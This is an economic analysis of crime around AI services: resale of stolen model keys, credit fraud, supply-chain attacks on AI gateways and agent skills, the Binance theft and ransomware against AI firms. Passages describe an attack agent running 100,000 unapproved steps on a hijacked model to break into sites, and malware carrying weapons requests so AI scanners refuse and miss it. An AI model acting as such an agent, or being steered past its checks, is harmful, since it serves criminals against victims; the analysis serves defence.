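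### Transfer stations and their customers

Transfer stations do the same job as mixers, but much of their trade is public. Unit 42 found many advertisements on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, including one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 32.9 yuan, a little under $5. Many stations run on the same few open-source programs, which handle billing and switch between keys, so a new operator doesn't have to write any software. The difficult part is getting keys that somebody else pays for, because an operator who bought tokens at full price and sold them at a discount would lose money.

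Some buyers can't afford the official price or don't want to pay it. Programmers who use AI agents use far more tokens than people who chat with a model, and many of the stations' customers are developers looking for a cheaper way to work. The sellers' websites often look professional, and Kirk thinks some customers don't realise at first that they are breaking the provider's terms.

Other buyers can't get the models legally at any price. People in China have no direct access to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the Chinese government or the provider blocks it. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that the Chinese-language offers Okta found were larger and more numerous than the English ones. Okta considers it highly probable that people in China use these services, though its evidence is indirect, such as the email addresses and network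 connections used for sign-ups.

Criminals buy access because it hides who they are. A provider that detects an attack sees only a retailer's account, and if it bans that account, the attacker moves to another. ReliaQuest lists discounted premium accounts among the goods sold in an underground market for AI, along with instructions for misusing commercial models and models sold for criminal use. Companies that build their own models also buy access through transfer stations, to collect answers for distillation.

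### What buyers really get

A customer of a transfer station can't easily tell which model is answering. The station's software routes each request, and Unit 42 warns that some may go to inferior models. Operators can profit from this substitution because open-weight models are often many times cheaper than frontier ones. Suppose a customer pays $10 for tokens with a list price of $100. If the operator secretly uses an open-weight model that costs $3 to run, the operator makes $7 without using any stolen access. An operator who sells unlimited use for a flat fee has even more reason to switch models, because heavy users use up stolen keys without paying more.

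Buyers have little protection, since they can hardly complain to the company whose terms they are breaking. They are therefore likely to offer less than they would for access they could trust, so some of the discount may reflect the risk of getting a fake rather than the low cost of stolen goods. Resellers who deliver what they promise would also have to accept these lower prices. Some sellers try to win trust with guarantees. In September 2026 John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told the Financial Times that some replace a login free of charge if the AI company bans it, according to IT之家's news report *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). Such a guarantee covers lost access, but it doesn't prove which model the buyer is getting.

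ITPro points out that a gateway's operator can also read every prompt buyers send and could sell the collection to someone training a model. The risk is greater for programmers, whose AI agents send files and command results along with each question. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a researcher's decoy server that someone had listed as a source of free AI. A stranger's coding agent connected to it and sent its session history, the names of the folders it was working in and the output of commands it had run. The researcher did nothing with the data, but a criminal could have used it to find another victim.

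### Free trials and promotional credits

Some cheap access comes from abusing free credits rather than stealing from other customers. AI and cloud companies give these credits to new users, and fraudsters open large numbers of accounts to collect them. A service called Poison Claude pools the $100 credits that Amazon gives to new cloud customers and charges 5% to 15% of the official price per token. The service had nearly 900 active users, according to Okta, which found the number through a mistake in the service's settings.

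In this scheme, the company that gave away the credits bears the cost, so no customer receives a surprise bill. Each $100 credit brings in $5 to $15. If all 900 users used $100 worth of tokens a month, Poison Claude would take in $4,500 to $13,500 a month and need 900 new accounts each month. Fraudsters use bots to sign up because they need so many accounts. In one month, Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts to open trial accounts at an AI video company, from only 251 internet addresses.

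Start-up credits are worth more to criminals. Google offers up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000. Sold at a tenth of list price, Google's maximum would bring in $35,000, as much as 3,500 of Amazon's credits at the same rate. A service called Ecomagent says its low prices come from start-up credits, but it would have reason to say so if it were using stolen keys.

A low price doesn't prove that a key was stolen. Google only infers that Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month, runs on stolen keys. Discount sellers don't publish their sources, and one pool can mix stolen keys with fraudulent trials, so nobody knows what share of the trade depends on theft.

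### Prices and quantities

| Reported | Goods | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Models from over 30 providers, sold by silver.inc | 40% to 60% below list | Cohen and Fogel |
| September 2026 | AI access on the illicit market | sometimes 70% to 90% below standard subscriptions | Kirk |
| 2026 | Claude models by the token, sold by Poison Claude | 85% to 95% below list | ITPro |
| September 2026 | Access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | up to 97% below list | IT之家 |
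| November 2026 | Unlimited use, sold by Jet Night | about $60 a month | David |

The discounts appear to have grown during 2026, but this may not mean that stolen access has become more plentiful, because the sellers are offering different things. A stolen login to a $200 subscription, which would cost $6 at 97% off, may stop working the next day and has the subscription's usual limits. A gateway that bills by the token and replaces keys that stop working is a better product, so its seller can charge more. The 97% discount is also the largest that Google's researchers saw, not a typical one.

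Sales volumes are harder to find than prices. TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web* reports that the security company eSentire found criminals selling more than 400 stolen AI account logins a day at about $15 each. That is roughly $6,000 a day in total, or $2.2 million a year, a small market by the standards of ransomware. Gateways handle far more. Unit 42 says these "transfer stations" can generate tens of millions of requests and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees a day, or roughly a cent a request at list price. Reselling $300,000 of usage a day at a 90% discount would bring in $30,000, provided that paying customers made all the requests.

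### Why access earns more than mining

The two crimes use similar break-ins, and a thief can use the same stolen cloud login for either. They differ mainly in how much the thief makes from each victim. The table compares what a thief would make for every $100,000 charged to the victim, using the ratios from the mining estimates above.

| Use of the stolen account | Thief's income per $100,000 billed |
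|---|---|
| Sell access at 50% below list | $50,000 |
| Sell access at 90% below list | $10,000 |
| Sell access at 97% below list | $3,000 |
| Mine on H100s | about $2,900 to $3,800 |
| Mine on ordinary servers (Sysdig, 2022) | about $1,900 |

Reselling stolen access at a 90% discount earns roughly three to five times as much as mining cryptocurrency, but the advantage disappears at a 97% discount. The comparison assumes that the thief sells every token the victim pays for, which isn't true of a flat-fee service.

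Reselling stolen access can also bring in money faster than mining, which matters because a stolen key works only until its owner notices. The reseller doesn't need to find or start any GPUs, because the provider already has them running. At $2.77 a day per H100, a criminal would need about 3,600 of them to mine $10,000 in a day. To make $10,000 by reselling access at a 90% discount, the criminal needs enough customers and one victim with a bill like the largest in Google's report.

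The other terms of the formula mostly favor the trade too. Any company with a cloud account is a possible victim, even if it has no AI servers. Testing keys automatically costs almost nothing, so a low success rate hardly matters. Customers pay in advance, often in cryptocurrency, so the reseller has no ransom to negotiate. However, the reseller has to pay whoever stole the keys, and also has to advertise, which makes the expected penalty higher than for a miner who never deals with anybody.

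A reseller's income is limited mainly by how much access people want to buy, whereas a mining pool accepts whatever a miner produces. A flat-fee service with 900 users, as many as Poison Claude had, would take $54,000 a month at Jet Night's price. That is about a third of the median ransom among Coveware clients who paid, but it would come in every month while the supply of keys lasted.

Mining can sometimes earn a thief more than reselling. SiliconANGLE reports that a thief who hijacked an American technology company's cloud account mined about $41,000 worth of Monero, and changed settings to stop the company from taking its machines back. A reseller charging a tenth of list price would have to sell usage worth $410,000 at list price to earn as much. But according to Muncaster, Google expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking over cryptojacking. In *LLM raiders and how to repel them*, Kaspersky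 also expects LLMjacking to grow to an industrial scale as subscriptions become more expensive and AI chips remain scarce. Both companies sell security products, but their forecasts fit the arithmetic as long as resellers' discounts stay well below 97%.

This trade closely fits Lyne and MacColl's account, since access brokers, resale websites and guaranteed replacements all existed before language models. AI added a product that many people want to buy and that the thief can supply at someone else's expense.

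### The agent in Symantec's decoy

Criminals can use the access they steal instead of selling it. In summer 2026 the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attack agent tried to use it as its model. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), the agent sent instructions to find new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

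A day later, a second request from another address asked the model to decode a command. The command was a script for installing a Monero miner, apparently written for camera servers. Symantec didn't run the script or carry out the agent's instructions, so the case is evidence of what the operators intended, not of whether the method works. The decoy recorded more than 127,000 requests in all. Most were searches for AI models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed settings, so the total is a poor measure of how common such agents are.

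The plan makes economic sense only if the model is free. With a hijacked model, the agent would make money from the first machine it infected. At a cent a request, however, 100,000 steps would cost $1,000, and an agent's requests usually cost more because each one includes a long record of the previous steps. TeamTNT seems to have earned at most about 80 cents from each machine it hijacked. At that rate, the agent would have to infect at least 1,250 machines to cover the $1,000.

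In the market for stolen access, this is the best evidence so far for Carlini and colleagues' prediction about cheap labour. It relied on falling prices, but theft cuts the price to almost nothing immediately. Sysdig makes a similar point about another attack tool, which ran on someone's open Ollama server and made hundreds of requests to the model in each attack. Such a server has no usage quota or bill, but it usually runs a smaller model than the frontier ones, so the criminal's free labour is not the most skilled.

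Intruders also used Zenity Labs' decoys to power their tools. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the company's sensors recorded nearly 10,000 attempted attacks. Evidence from two companies' decoys is stronger than evidence from one company's, but neither company has reported what any of these agents earned.

### What could shrink the trade

A spending cap limits how much a thief can make from each victim. The Mexican firm in the earlier example normally spent about $180 a month on Gemini. With a hard cap of $500, a thief reselling at a 90% discount could have made at most $50, compared with $8,200 from the $82,000 bill. An alert is weaker than a cap because someone has to read it and act, and thieves can run up thousands of dollars in charges overnight. Caps also don't stop a thief who controls an administrator's account. Unit 42 describes intruders who removed billing limits and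 turned off alerts before they started. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one intruder monitored the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

Stolen keys are harder to resell if they expire within an hour. A thief can still do a lot in that time, as the 200,000 requests in two minutes show, but at a list price of one cent each, those requests would be worth $2,000, and perhaps $200 to a reseller. A reseller would also need a constant supply of fresh keys to keep customers connected all month. Companies can also make a key work only from their own network addresses, so a copy is useless to anyone outside. These measures cost a large company little, but they don't help much if the thief is still inside the network and can issue new keys.

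Identity checks work against fake accounts. Anthropic now asks some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. Since a $100 credit brings a fraudster only $5 to $15, a check that adds $15 to the cost of each fake account would eliminate the profit. It wouldn't affect stolen company keys, and it might send more people to resellers, because people in blocked countries who can't pass the check still want the model.

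Falling token prices would hurt sellers of stolen access if customers decided that a small saving wasn't worth the risk. Lower prices would also reduce both the victim's bill and the reseller's income, unless customers used more tokens. The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly, but many buyers want the newest model, which is usually expensive, and agents use more tokens than chatbots.

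The best-documented legal action against this trade so far is Microsoft's civil suit against a group it calls Storm-2139, which became public in January 2025. The group used stolen customer keys to get into Microsoft's AI services. Some members wrote tools for making images that Microsoft prohibits, and others adapted them and supplied them to customers along with the stolen access. Customers used them to make pictures that included fake sexual images of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, after which members began blaming one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the developers, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities.

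A civil suit can take away a website but can't send anyone to prison. The trade grew a good deal in the year after the seizure, so closing one seller did not discourage the others. In January 2026 silver.inc was still open, on a Dutch hosting service that had drawn thousands of abuse complaints. Resellers are vulnerable in a way that thieves and miners are not, because customers must be able to find and pay them easily. Cutting off a reseller's PayPal account would leave the thieves who supply it with fewer buyers, though it would not recover any keys.

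## Why agent platforms attract thieves

Resellers of stolen access need a steady supply of working keys, and agent platforms store many of them in one place. These platforms often also hold keys to things worth far more than a model account, such as a company's databases. If that makes the platforms unusually profitable to rob, criminals should begin to choose victims because they run agents, instead of scanning for any open machine.

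### What the platforms hold

The more an agent can do, the more its keys are worth. A coding agent can change a company's source code and often start programs in the company's cloud account. An office assistant may be able to send messages in its user's name. Tool servers, which connect agents to other software, may hold database passwords.

The malware that criminals hid in the LiteLLM gateway in March 2026 searched for much more than the model keys stored there. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, posted a list of the files it looked for. They include database passwords and a computer's records of the commands people have typed, which sometimes contain passwords too. The list also includes the folders where software for nine cryptocurrencies stores its data.

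Some agents handle money directly, and a thief who took over one that can send cryptocurrency would not need to find a buyer. The OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026), an entry in its list of AI incidents and hazards, describes software that lets agents make payments on more than 25 blockchains. In August the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. According to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), it has no built-in loss limits, so the amount at risk depends on the limits customers set. Both entries describe possible harm, and neither reports a theft.

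### One break-in, several buyers

Most of what a platform holds already has a market, and the prices given earlier are a rough guide to what each item could bring in.

| What the thief takes | Who pays | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Model keys | Customers of resale services | 3% to 60% of list price |
| A login to a company's network | Ransomware gangs, through access brokers | $439 on average in 2026 |
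| A mailbox | A state | $10,000 to $75,000, according to the i-Soon indictment |
| Code, databases and private files | The victim | $150,000, the median ransom among Coveware's clients who paid |
| A cryptocurrency wallet | Nobody; the thief moves the coins | Whatever is in it |

When one break-in can yield several kinds of loot, the takings per victim in the profit formula are the sum q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + …, where v is the sale price of each kind and q is the chance that the thief finds it and gets paid. The thief still pays for only one break-in.

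Suppose a thief breaks into 100 gateways and makes $500 from the model keys on each, for a total of $50,000. Ten of the gateways also yield a network login that a broker buys for $439, which adds $4,390. Five have wallets containing $2,000 each, which adds $10,000. Two lead to ransoms of $150,000 each, and the thief gets 15%, the share that the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee for access. That adds $45,000 and brings the total to $109,390. If each break-in cost $800, a thief who sold only the model keys would lose $30,000, while one who used all four sources of income would make about $29,000.

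The frequencies are invented, but the example shows where the money is likely to come from. Three quarters of the extra income comes from the two ransoms. A thief would get the same ransoms from any server that gave access to those two companies' networks, even one unrelated to AI.

Adding up the value of everything stolen also overstates what it is worth to the thief, because using one item can make the rest useless. A victim that receives a ransom note or notices an enormous bill for model use will replace every key it can find. The thief therefore has to start by selling the items whose use the owner is least likely to notice, or sell everything at once to different buyers, who then race to use it before the owner reacts. Few criminals have buyers for all five kinds of stolen goods, which gives them a reason to work with partners.

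### The poisoning of LiteLLM

TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, carried out the largest known theft of this kind. It used a supply-chain attack, planting malware in software that others install.

In March 2026, the gang mostly targeted non-AI software. It attacked Trivy, a security scanner, on 19 March and tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. Between those attacks, it released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Datadog Security Labs, the worm stole programmers' publishing keys, looked up which packages each key could update, and republished those packages with the malware inside. It infected at least 47 packages, 44 of them from two publishers.

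The gang attacked LiteLLM on 24 March. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build process, and Willison thinks the earlier attack probably gave the gang the key to publish on PyPI, the Python equivalent of npm. The gang uploaded two poisoned versions, which PyPI no longer offers.

The number of victims is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* gives LiteLLM more than 95 million downloads a month, which is over 130,000 an hour. Far fewer companies could have been affected, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many request a fixed older version. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* reported an early estimate of about 500,000 stolen credentials, without a clear basis for it. Attackers can steal dozens of credentials from one machine, so even if the figure is right, the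 number of machines was much smaller. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google's Mandiant unit worked on numerous cases from the campaign, but it gives no total.

Google's analysts also say the gang made money by passing stolen credentials to ransomware and data-theft groups through partnerships. PolySwarm's *Inside TeamPCP's Supply Chain Offensive* (2026), published a week later by a company that sells malware detection, calls the evidence for such partnerships limited and unconfirmed. Google is probably the better source, since Mandiant had access to the victims' networks, but it identifies no partner or payment.

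The partnerships make sense because TeamPCP could earn more from a share of ransoms than from selling the credentials. Selling 500,000 credentials at $1 each would bring in $500,000, if anyone would buy that many when they might no longer work. If one in 10,000 led to a ransom of $150,000, the 50 ransoms would total $7.5 million, and a 15% share would give TeamPCP about $1.1 million. TeamPCP would also avoid the slow work of negotiating with 50 victims.

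Not everything the gang did was for money. Datadog Security Labs reported that by 22 March, the domain that served the npm worm was also serving a script that checked a computer's time zone and language settings, then destroyed only some victims' systems. The gang couldn't ransom a destroyed system or use it to mine cryptocurrency.

### The search for AI tools

After taking over LiteLLM, TeamPCP published altered copies of tool servers and put malicious code into GitHub projects that AI coding assistants copy, according to SiliconANGLE's account of Google's September report. The gang's password stealer, DUSTMAKER, hides files in the folders that the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor create inside a project. Few programmers look through those folders, and the AI tools treat their contents as normal.

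PolySwarm reports that in the attack on Checkmarx's code-checking tool KICS, the gang's malware collected AI tools' settings files as well as cloud credentials and other keys. Within about a day, someone had used a stolen npm key to publish a malicious version of the command-line program for Bitwarden, a password manager. An account linked to the gang later offered what it said was code from the AI company Mistral, without giving proof.

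The attackers have also adapted to AI defences. Some of their malware contains extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, which do nothing when the program runs. Google's analysts think the gang put them there so that an AI security scanner would refuse to process the file and miss the malicious code.

### Add-ons for personal agents

OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers, where it can read files and run programs. Users extend it with skills, packages of instructions and code for a particular task, and get many of them from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reported security problems with skills. Google Threat Intelligence Group then saw criminals distributing malicious packages that were disguised as skills and ran hidden code on the user's machine.

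Writing a malicious skill takes little work, and each further victim requires no extra work or money, so the attack is scalable in Herley's sense. The criminal doesn't have to look for victims or break in, because users install the skill themselves and have already given the agent wide access. Google's analysts expect this ease to attract many kinds of attacker. They also warn about legitimate skills that don't protect passwords properly, because a malicious skill or an ordinary infostealer can steal the passwords.

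The amount criminals have earned this way is unknown. Google's report gives neither the number of malicious skills nor the amount stolen, so it shows that the method exists but not that it is profitable. Criminals probably earn little per victim on average, because most people's agents give access to only one person's mail and files. A few users will have large cryptocurrency wallets, though, and criminals can find them with little effort by having the malware check every machine.

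OpenClaw's response makes the attack slightly harder. VirusTotal now checks what each skill's code does before the skill appears on ClawHub, which then approves it, adds a warning for users or blocks it. A criminal whose skill fails can change it and try again, as criminals have long done with phone apps and browser extensions. The check still reduces the number of victims by shortening the time a malicious skill stays available.

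### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves used a company's own AI tool to steal about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft on record.

The thieves spent five months preparing. In June an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing developer software (Landymore, 2026, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*). Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but by then the thieves knew what his job was and who his colleagues were.

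*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rest of the company's timeline. In September, someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company contacted another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the thieves used the engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers. Within four minutes, they emptied five online wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency. They then took bitcoin and other coins.

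The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group. North Korea denies the accusation. The FBI had already blamed the group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Michael Barnhart, a researcher quoted in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), says the group quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so the launderers bear the risk that the funds will be frozen.

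By 3 November the authorities and cryptocurrency companies had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen money. If the thieves kept half of the other $3.45 billion after paying launderers, they would have made about $1.7 billion. Even if the operation cost $10 million, the upper limit for RAND's fourth class of attacker, a 0.6% chance of success would have been enough to break even. The expected penalty is close to zero for people who work for a government that won't hand them over. No gateway full of model keys could be worth nearly as much, and the thieves would have wanted to rob Binance even without its AI tool.

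### What the AI tool contributed

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the AI tool was the only new thing about the attack on Binance. The thieves otherwise relied on a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. He thinks people have worried since 2023 about what hackers can do with AI but have hardly asked what hackers can do with their victims' AI. He considers the Binance hack the first large case on the public record to raise that question.

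Segal sells software that looks for suspicious behaviour in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but the steps he lists match Binance's timeline. He adds that an engineer who suspects an interview was fake has a reason not to report it, because he would have to tell his employer that he was looking for another job. He doesn't claim that this happened at Binance.

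Statements by Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, suggest that AI may have mattered more than Segal allows. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports her saying that the company loosened some staff permissions while adopting AI. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that she thought the excessive access might be connected to the theft, though nobody has established the final technical cause. The broad permission on Segal's list of ordinary failings could be one Binance granted to make its AI tools work. If so, adopting AI helped the thieves even at steps where they used no AI.

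The Binance case is evidence about the chance of success, not the choice of target. An AI tool that can act on colleagues' computers lets an intruder reach whatever the company keeps in fewer steps. Criminals who already rob exchanges or extort law firms would benefit from such tools even if they kept the same targets.

### Ordinary thefts with AI victims

A sceptic can make much the same argument about TeamPCP, that the gang attacked popular developer software and in 2026 some of that software is for AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the gang's methods as "traditional supply chain tactics" and says attackers have not found a way to defeat the core security of frontier models. PolySwarm lists seven compromises in March and April: Trivy, KICS, LiteLLM, the communications company Telnyx, Xinference, Bitwarden's program and elementary-data, a tool for monitoring data. Only LiteLLM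 and Xinference, which runs AI models, are mainly AI products.

The route to LiteLLM also fits the sceptic's view. If the gang got the publishing key through Trivy, it may not have set out to rob an AI gateway, but simply used the most widely downloaded package it could now alter. Lyne and MacColl would expect this, and would also expect the gang to hand the stolen keys to established extortion groups instead of inventing a new way to earn from AI. The ordinary miner that Darktrace found on an AI gateway is consistent with their view.

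TeamPCP's activity after March is harder to explain this way. Altered tool servers reach only people who use agents, and a gang interested in developers generally could have kept poisoning general-purpose packages. John Hultquist of Google told SiliconANGLE that groups like TeamPCP are a newer category, which goes after AI systems as companies build them into their operations. He may be right about where such groups are heading, but the gang was still attacking npm and Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software, while it was targeting agents. It could also have moved towards agents because programmers had started using them.

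The thefts would therefore probably have happened without AI, though through other packages and with somewhat different things stolen. AI added model keys, which criminals can resell within minutes, and led many companies to store their other keys in the same place. That should increase what criminals gain from each victim. To tell whether the increase is large enough to redirect criminals, we would need to compare how often they attack agent platforms and similar non-AI software.

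### Data that would show a difference

The number of attacks on AI software doesn't show whether thieves prefer it to other software, because its use is growing and more users mean more victims. It is more useful to compare rates, such as compromises per thousand packages, for AI packages and for other packages with similar download numbers and access to keys.

TeamPCP's seven compromises are too few to show whether the gang prefers AI software. If 10% of the packages it might have chosen were AI software and it picked at random, the chance that at least two of the seven would be AI packages is 1 − 0.9⁷ − 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or about 15%. If the share were 5%, the chance would be about 4%, and the result would start to look like a preference. Nobody has measured the share, and the picks weren't independent, since one theft supplied the key for the next.

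Read and McCarthy's October count has the same weakness. They counted at least nine companies that host AI developers' work and had disclosed security incidents. The count would be more informative if we also knew how many such companies there are and how many similar firms without AI customers had incidents that month.

Better evidence may exist that isn't public. Investigators who seized TeamPCP's servers could see which publishing keys it stole through Trivy and which it used. If it had hundreds to choose from and went straight for AI gateways, it targeted them deliberately. Access brokers' prices would also help. If a login to a company with an agent gateway sells for more than a login to a company of the same size and industry without one, ransomware gangs value what the gateway holds.

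ClawHub checks every skill, so it could publish the share it blocks for malicious behaviour. Comparing that with the share of new npm packages or browser extensions that turn out to be malicious would show whether criminals favour agent marketplaces, provided the comparison allowed for how strict each check is.

The most direct way for security companies to test whether attackers prefer AI services would be to use decoys. The decoys that Zenity Labs and Symantec ran imitated AI services, so they recorded what attackers do to such services but not whether attackers prefer them. A company could set up pairs of servers with the same weakness and the same planted cloud keys, make one look like an agent gateway and the other like an ordinary web application, and compare how many intruders come back after the first automated scan. Counting first visits would not help much because scanners hit everything,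 while an intruder who returns by hand has decided that the machine is worth the time.

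## What an AI company would pay in ransom

Extortionists don't need an outside buyer, because the victim pays them. This weakens one of the main reasons to think criminals will leave frontier AI developers alone, which is that few people would buy what they stole. Ransomware gangs also already know how to extort companies. But to extort an AI company, a gang must be able to cause a loss the company wants to avoid and convince it that paying will help.

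### When paying makes sense

Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, treat the ransom as a price. Each victim has a highest amount they would pay, which depends on how much they value their files and how far they trust the criminals. Someone with files worth $1,000 who doesn't expect to get them back would pay nothing. The gang's profit is

Π = Σ (pᵢ − c) · 1ᵢ − F

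where pᵢ is the demand made of victim i, c is the cost of handling a payment, 1ᵢ is 1 if the victim pays and 0 if not, and F is the fixed cost of running the malware.

A gang that can't tell rich victims from poor ones has to charge everyone the same. Suppose 40 of every 100 victims pay $300, and handling each payment costs $10. The gang makes $11,600. If it raises the price to $350 and only 30 pay, it makes $10,200 and should lower the price again. If 35 still pay, it makes $11,900 and should consider going higher. When the number of payers falls in a straight line as the price rises, fewer than half the victims pay at the most profitable price, so a low payment rate doesn't mean a gang is failing.

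Gangs earn more if they can set a price for each victim, so they look up companies' revenue or search stolen files for insurance policies. They can easily estimate what an AI company could pay because the press reports its funding and valuation.

Whatever the price, it makes financial sense to pay only if the demand is below the loss that paying could avoid, multiplied by the chance that paying does avoid it. Cartwright, Hernandez Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, add bargaining, using a model of kidnapping by the economist Reinhard Selten. The gang's best demand is

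D* = a/(1 + a) × W(1 − b)/(1 − q)

W is what the victim loses if the files are gone, b is the chance that they stay lost even after payment, and q is the chance that the police catch the gang, in which case the victim gets the money back. The remaining term, a, measures from 0 to 1 how likely the gang seems to destroy the files if the victim offers too little. If a is 0, the gang's best demand is also 0, because victims would offer next to nothing to a gang that accepts any offer. Even if a is close to 1 and there is almost no risk of arrest, the best demand is only about half of W(1 − b). A gang that refused all counter-offers could demand nearly all of W(1 − b).

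W is near zero for a victim with a recent backup. A gang gains nothing from the option to take the money and keep the decryption key, because victims who expected that wouldn't pay. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that a gang with many victims has an interest in always returning their files.

### What Dutch victims paid

In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied 430 attacks between 2019 and 2022 that organisations had reported to the Dutch police or taken to an incident response company. Of the victims, 121 (28%) paid. The mean payment was €431,002 and the median was €35,000, so a few large payments brought in most of the money.

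| Backups | Share of victims that paid | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | €50,608 |
| Existed, but unusable after the attack | 58% | €361,147 |
| Partly recoverable | 28% | €487,769 |
| Fully recoverable | 11% | €1,513,179 |

Victims without backups paid less often than those whose backups had failed, perhaps because companies with valuable data are more likely to make backups. Thirteen victims paid even though they could restore everything, some perhaps to stop a leak. One or two huge payments can make the average high in a group that small.

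Once the researchers allowed for other differences between victims, working backups made payment less likely but didn't change the amount paid. Data theft and insurance didn't make payment significantly more likely, but payments were 4.4 times as large when the gang had taken data and 2.7 times as large when the victim had insurance. The paper's abstract gives 5.5 and 2.8 instead. Companies with higher revenue also paid more.

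Paying to unlock files usually works. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (2025), Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied 119 Dutch victims who paid. Three never received a key, and eight received one that came late, worked only in part or was unusable at first. The researchers think both counts are probably too low, but a 90% chance of getting the files back is a reasonable working figure.

Another nine faced a second demand. One company paid about €10,000, and the gang then said this covered only one server and demanded about €1.3 million for the rest. The company had no backups but refused, and spent €2.5 million to €3.5 million on recovery. By the rule above, refusing was sensible if the company thought the gang had less than a 37% to 52% chance of keeping its word, a reasonable estimate given that the gang had just broken it.

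### Locked files and published files

A gang can lock or destroy a company's files, or it can copy them and threaten to publish the copy. Backups reduce the loss when files are locked or destroyed, but they don't prevent publication. For that reason, NCC Group's *We wait because we know you*, a study of ransom negotiations, describes the threat to publish as the stronger of the two.

A promise to delete stolen data is also harder for a gang to keep than a promise to supply a working decryption key. A victim can test a key on a few files before paying, and other victims soon hear about a gang whose keys don't work. But nobody can check that a gang has deleted its copy, so it has much less to lose by breaking that promise. Its partners in the attack may have copies too.

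In February 2024 an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency took over the systems of LockBit, a large ransomware group. The systems still held data from victims who had paid, The Record reported. The agency later established that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment, according to its *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. LockBit's public statements were also unreliable. After an attack on a children's hospital in 2022, its leader apologised and said he had blocked the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed with the group and built 127 more attacks.

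A promise not to publish is worth more than a promise to delete, because a victim can see whether its files appear on a leak site. None of the nine repeat demands in the Dutch data came from a gang threatening to leak stolen files it had kept. That is some evidence that gangs keep the promise not to publish for a while, though it comes from a few cases that are now several years old.

Some gangs claim to have stolen data when they haven't. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) model this in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, where gangs lie to raise the ransom and victims can't be sure whether the claim is true. An AI company could check a claim about stolen weights more easily than one about a few documents, because weights are large.

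### A file locker for AI models

JADEPUFFER, the largely autonomous attacker discussed earlier, relied only on denying its victim access to files. *JADEPUFFER evolves*, by Sysdig's head of threat research (Clark, 2026), describes the file locker that the attacker brought in July 2026 to a server it had already attacked. The locker encrypts about 180 types of file, including checkpoints, finished weights, training data and the indexes that AI applications use to search documents. Its built-in instructions for adding more types also use AI model files as examples, so whoever wrote it clearly had AI companies in mind.

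Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned model, an existing model that a company has trained further for its own purposes, costs $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineers' time. Many companies keep several models on the same storage, and the locker encrypts them all in one run. A backup restores only the last saved version, so the company may still have to repeat weeks or months of work. If the training data was on the same machine, the company has to reconstruct it before retraining the model.

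A company with no backups and a 90% chance of getting its files back should pay at most $67,500 to $450,000 for one fine-tuned model. Under the bargaining model, the gang's best demand is at most half of that, or about $34,000 to $225,000. The median ransom among Coveware's paying clients, $150,000, falls within that second range. Locking up one company's fine-tuned model is therefore about as profitable as ordinary ransomware.

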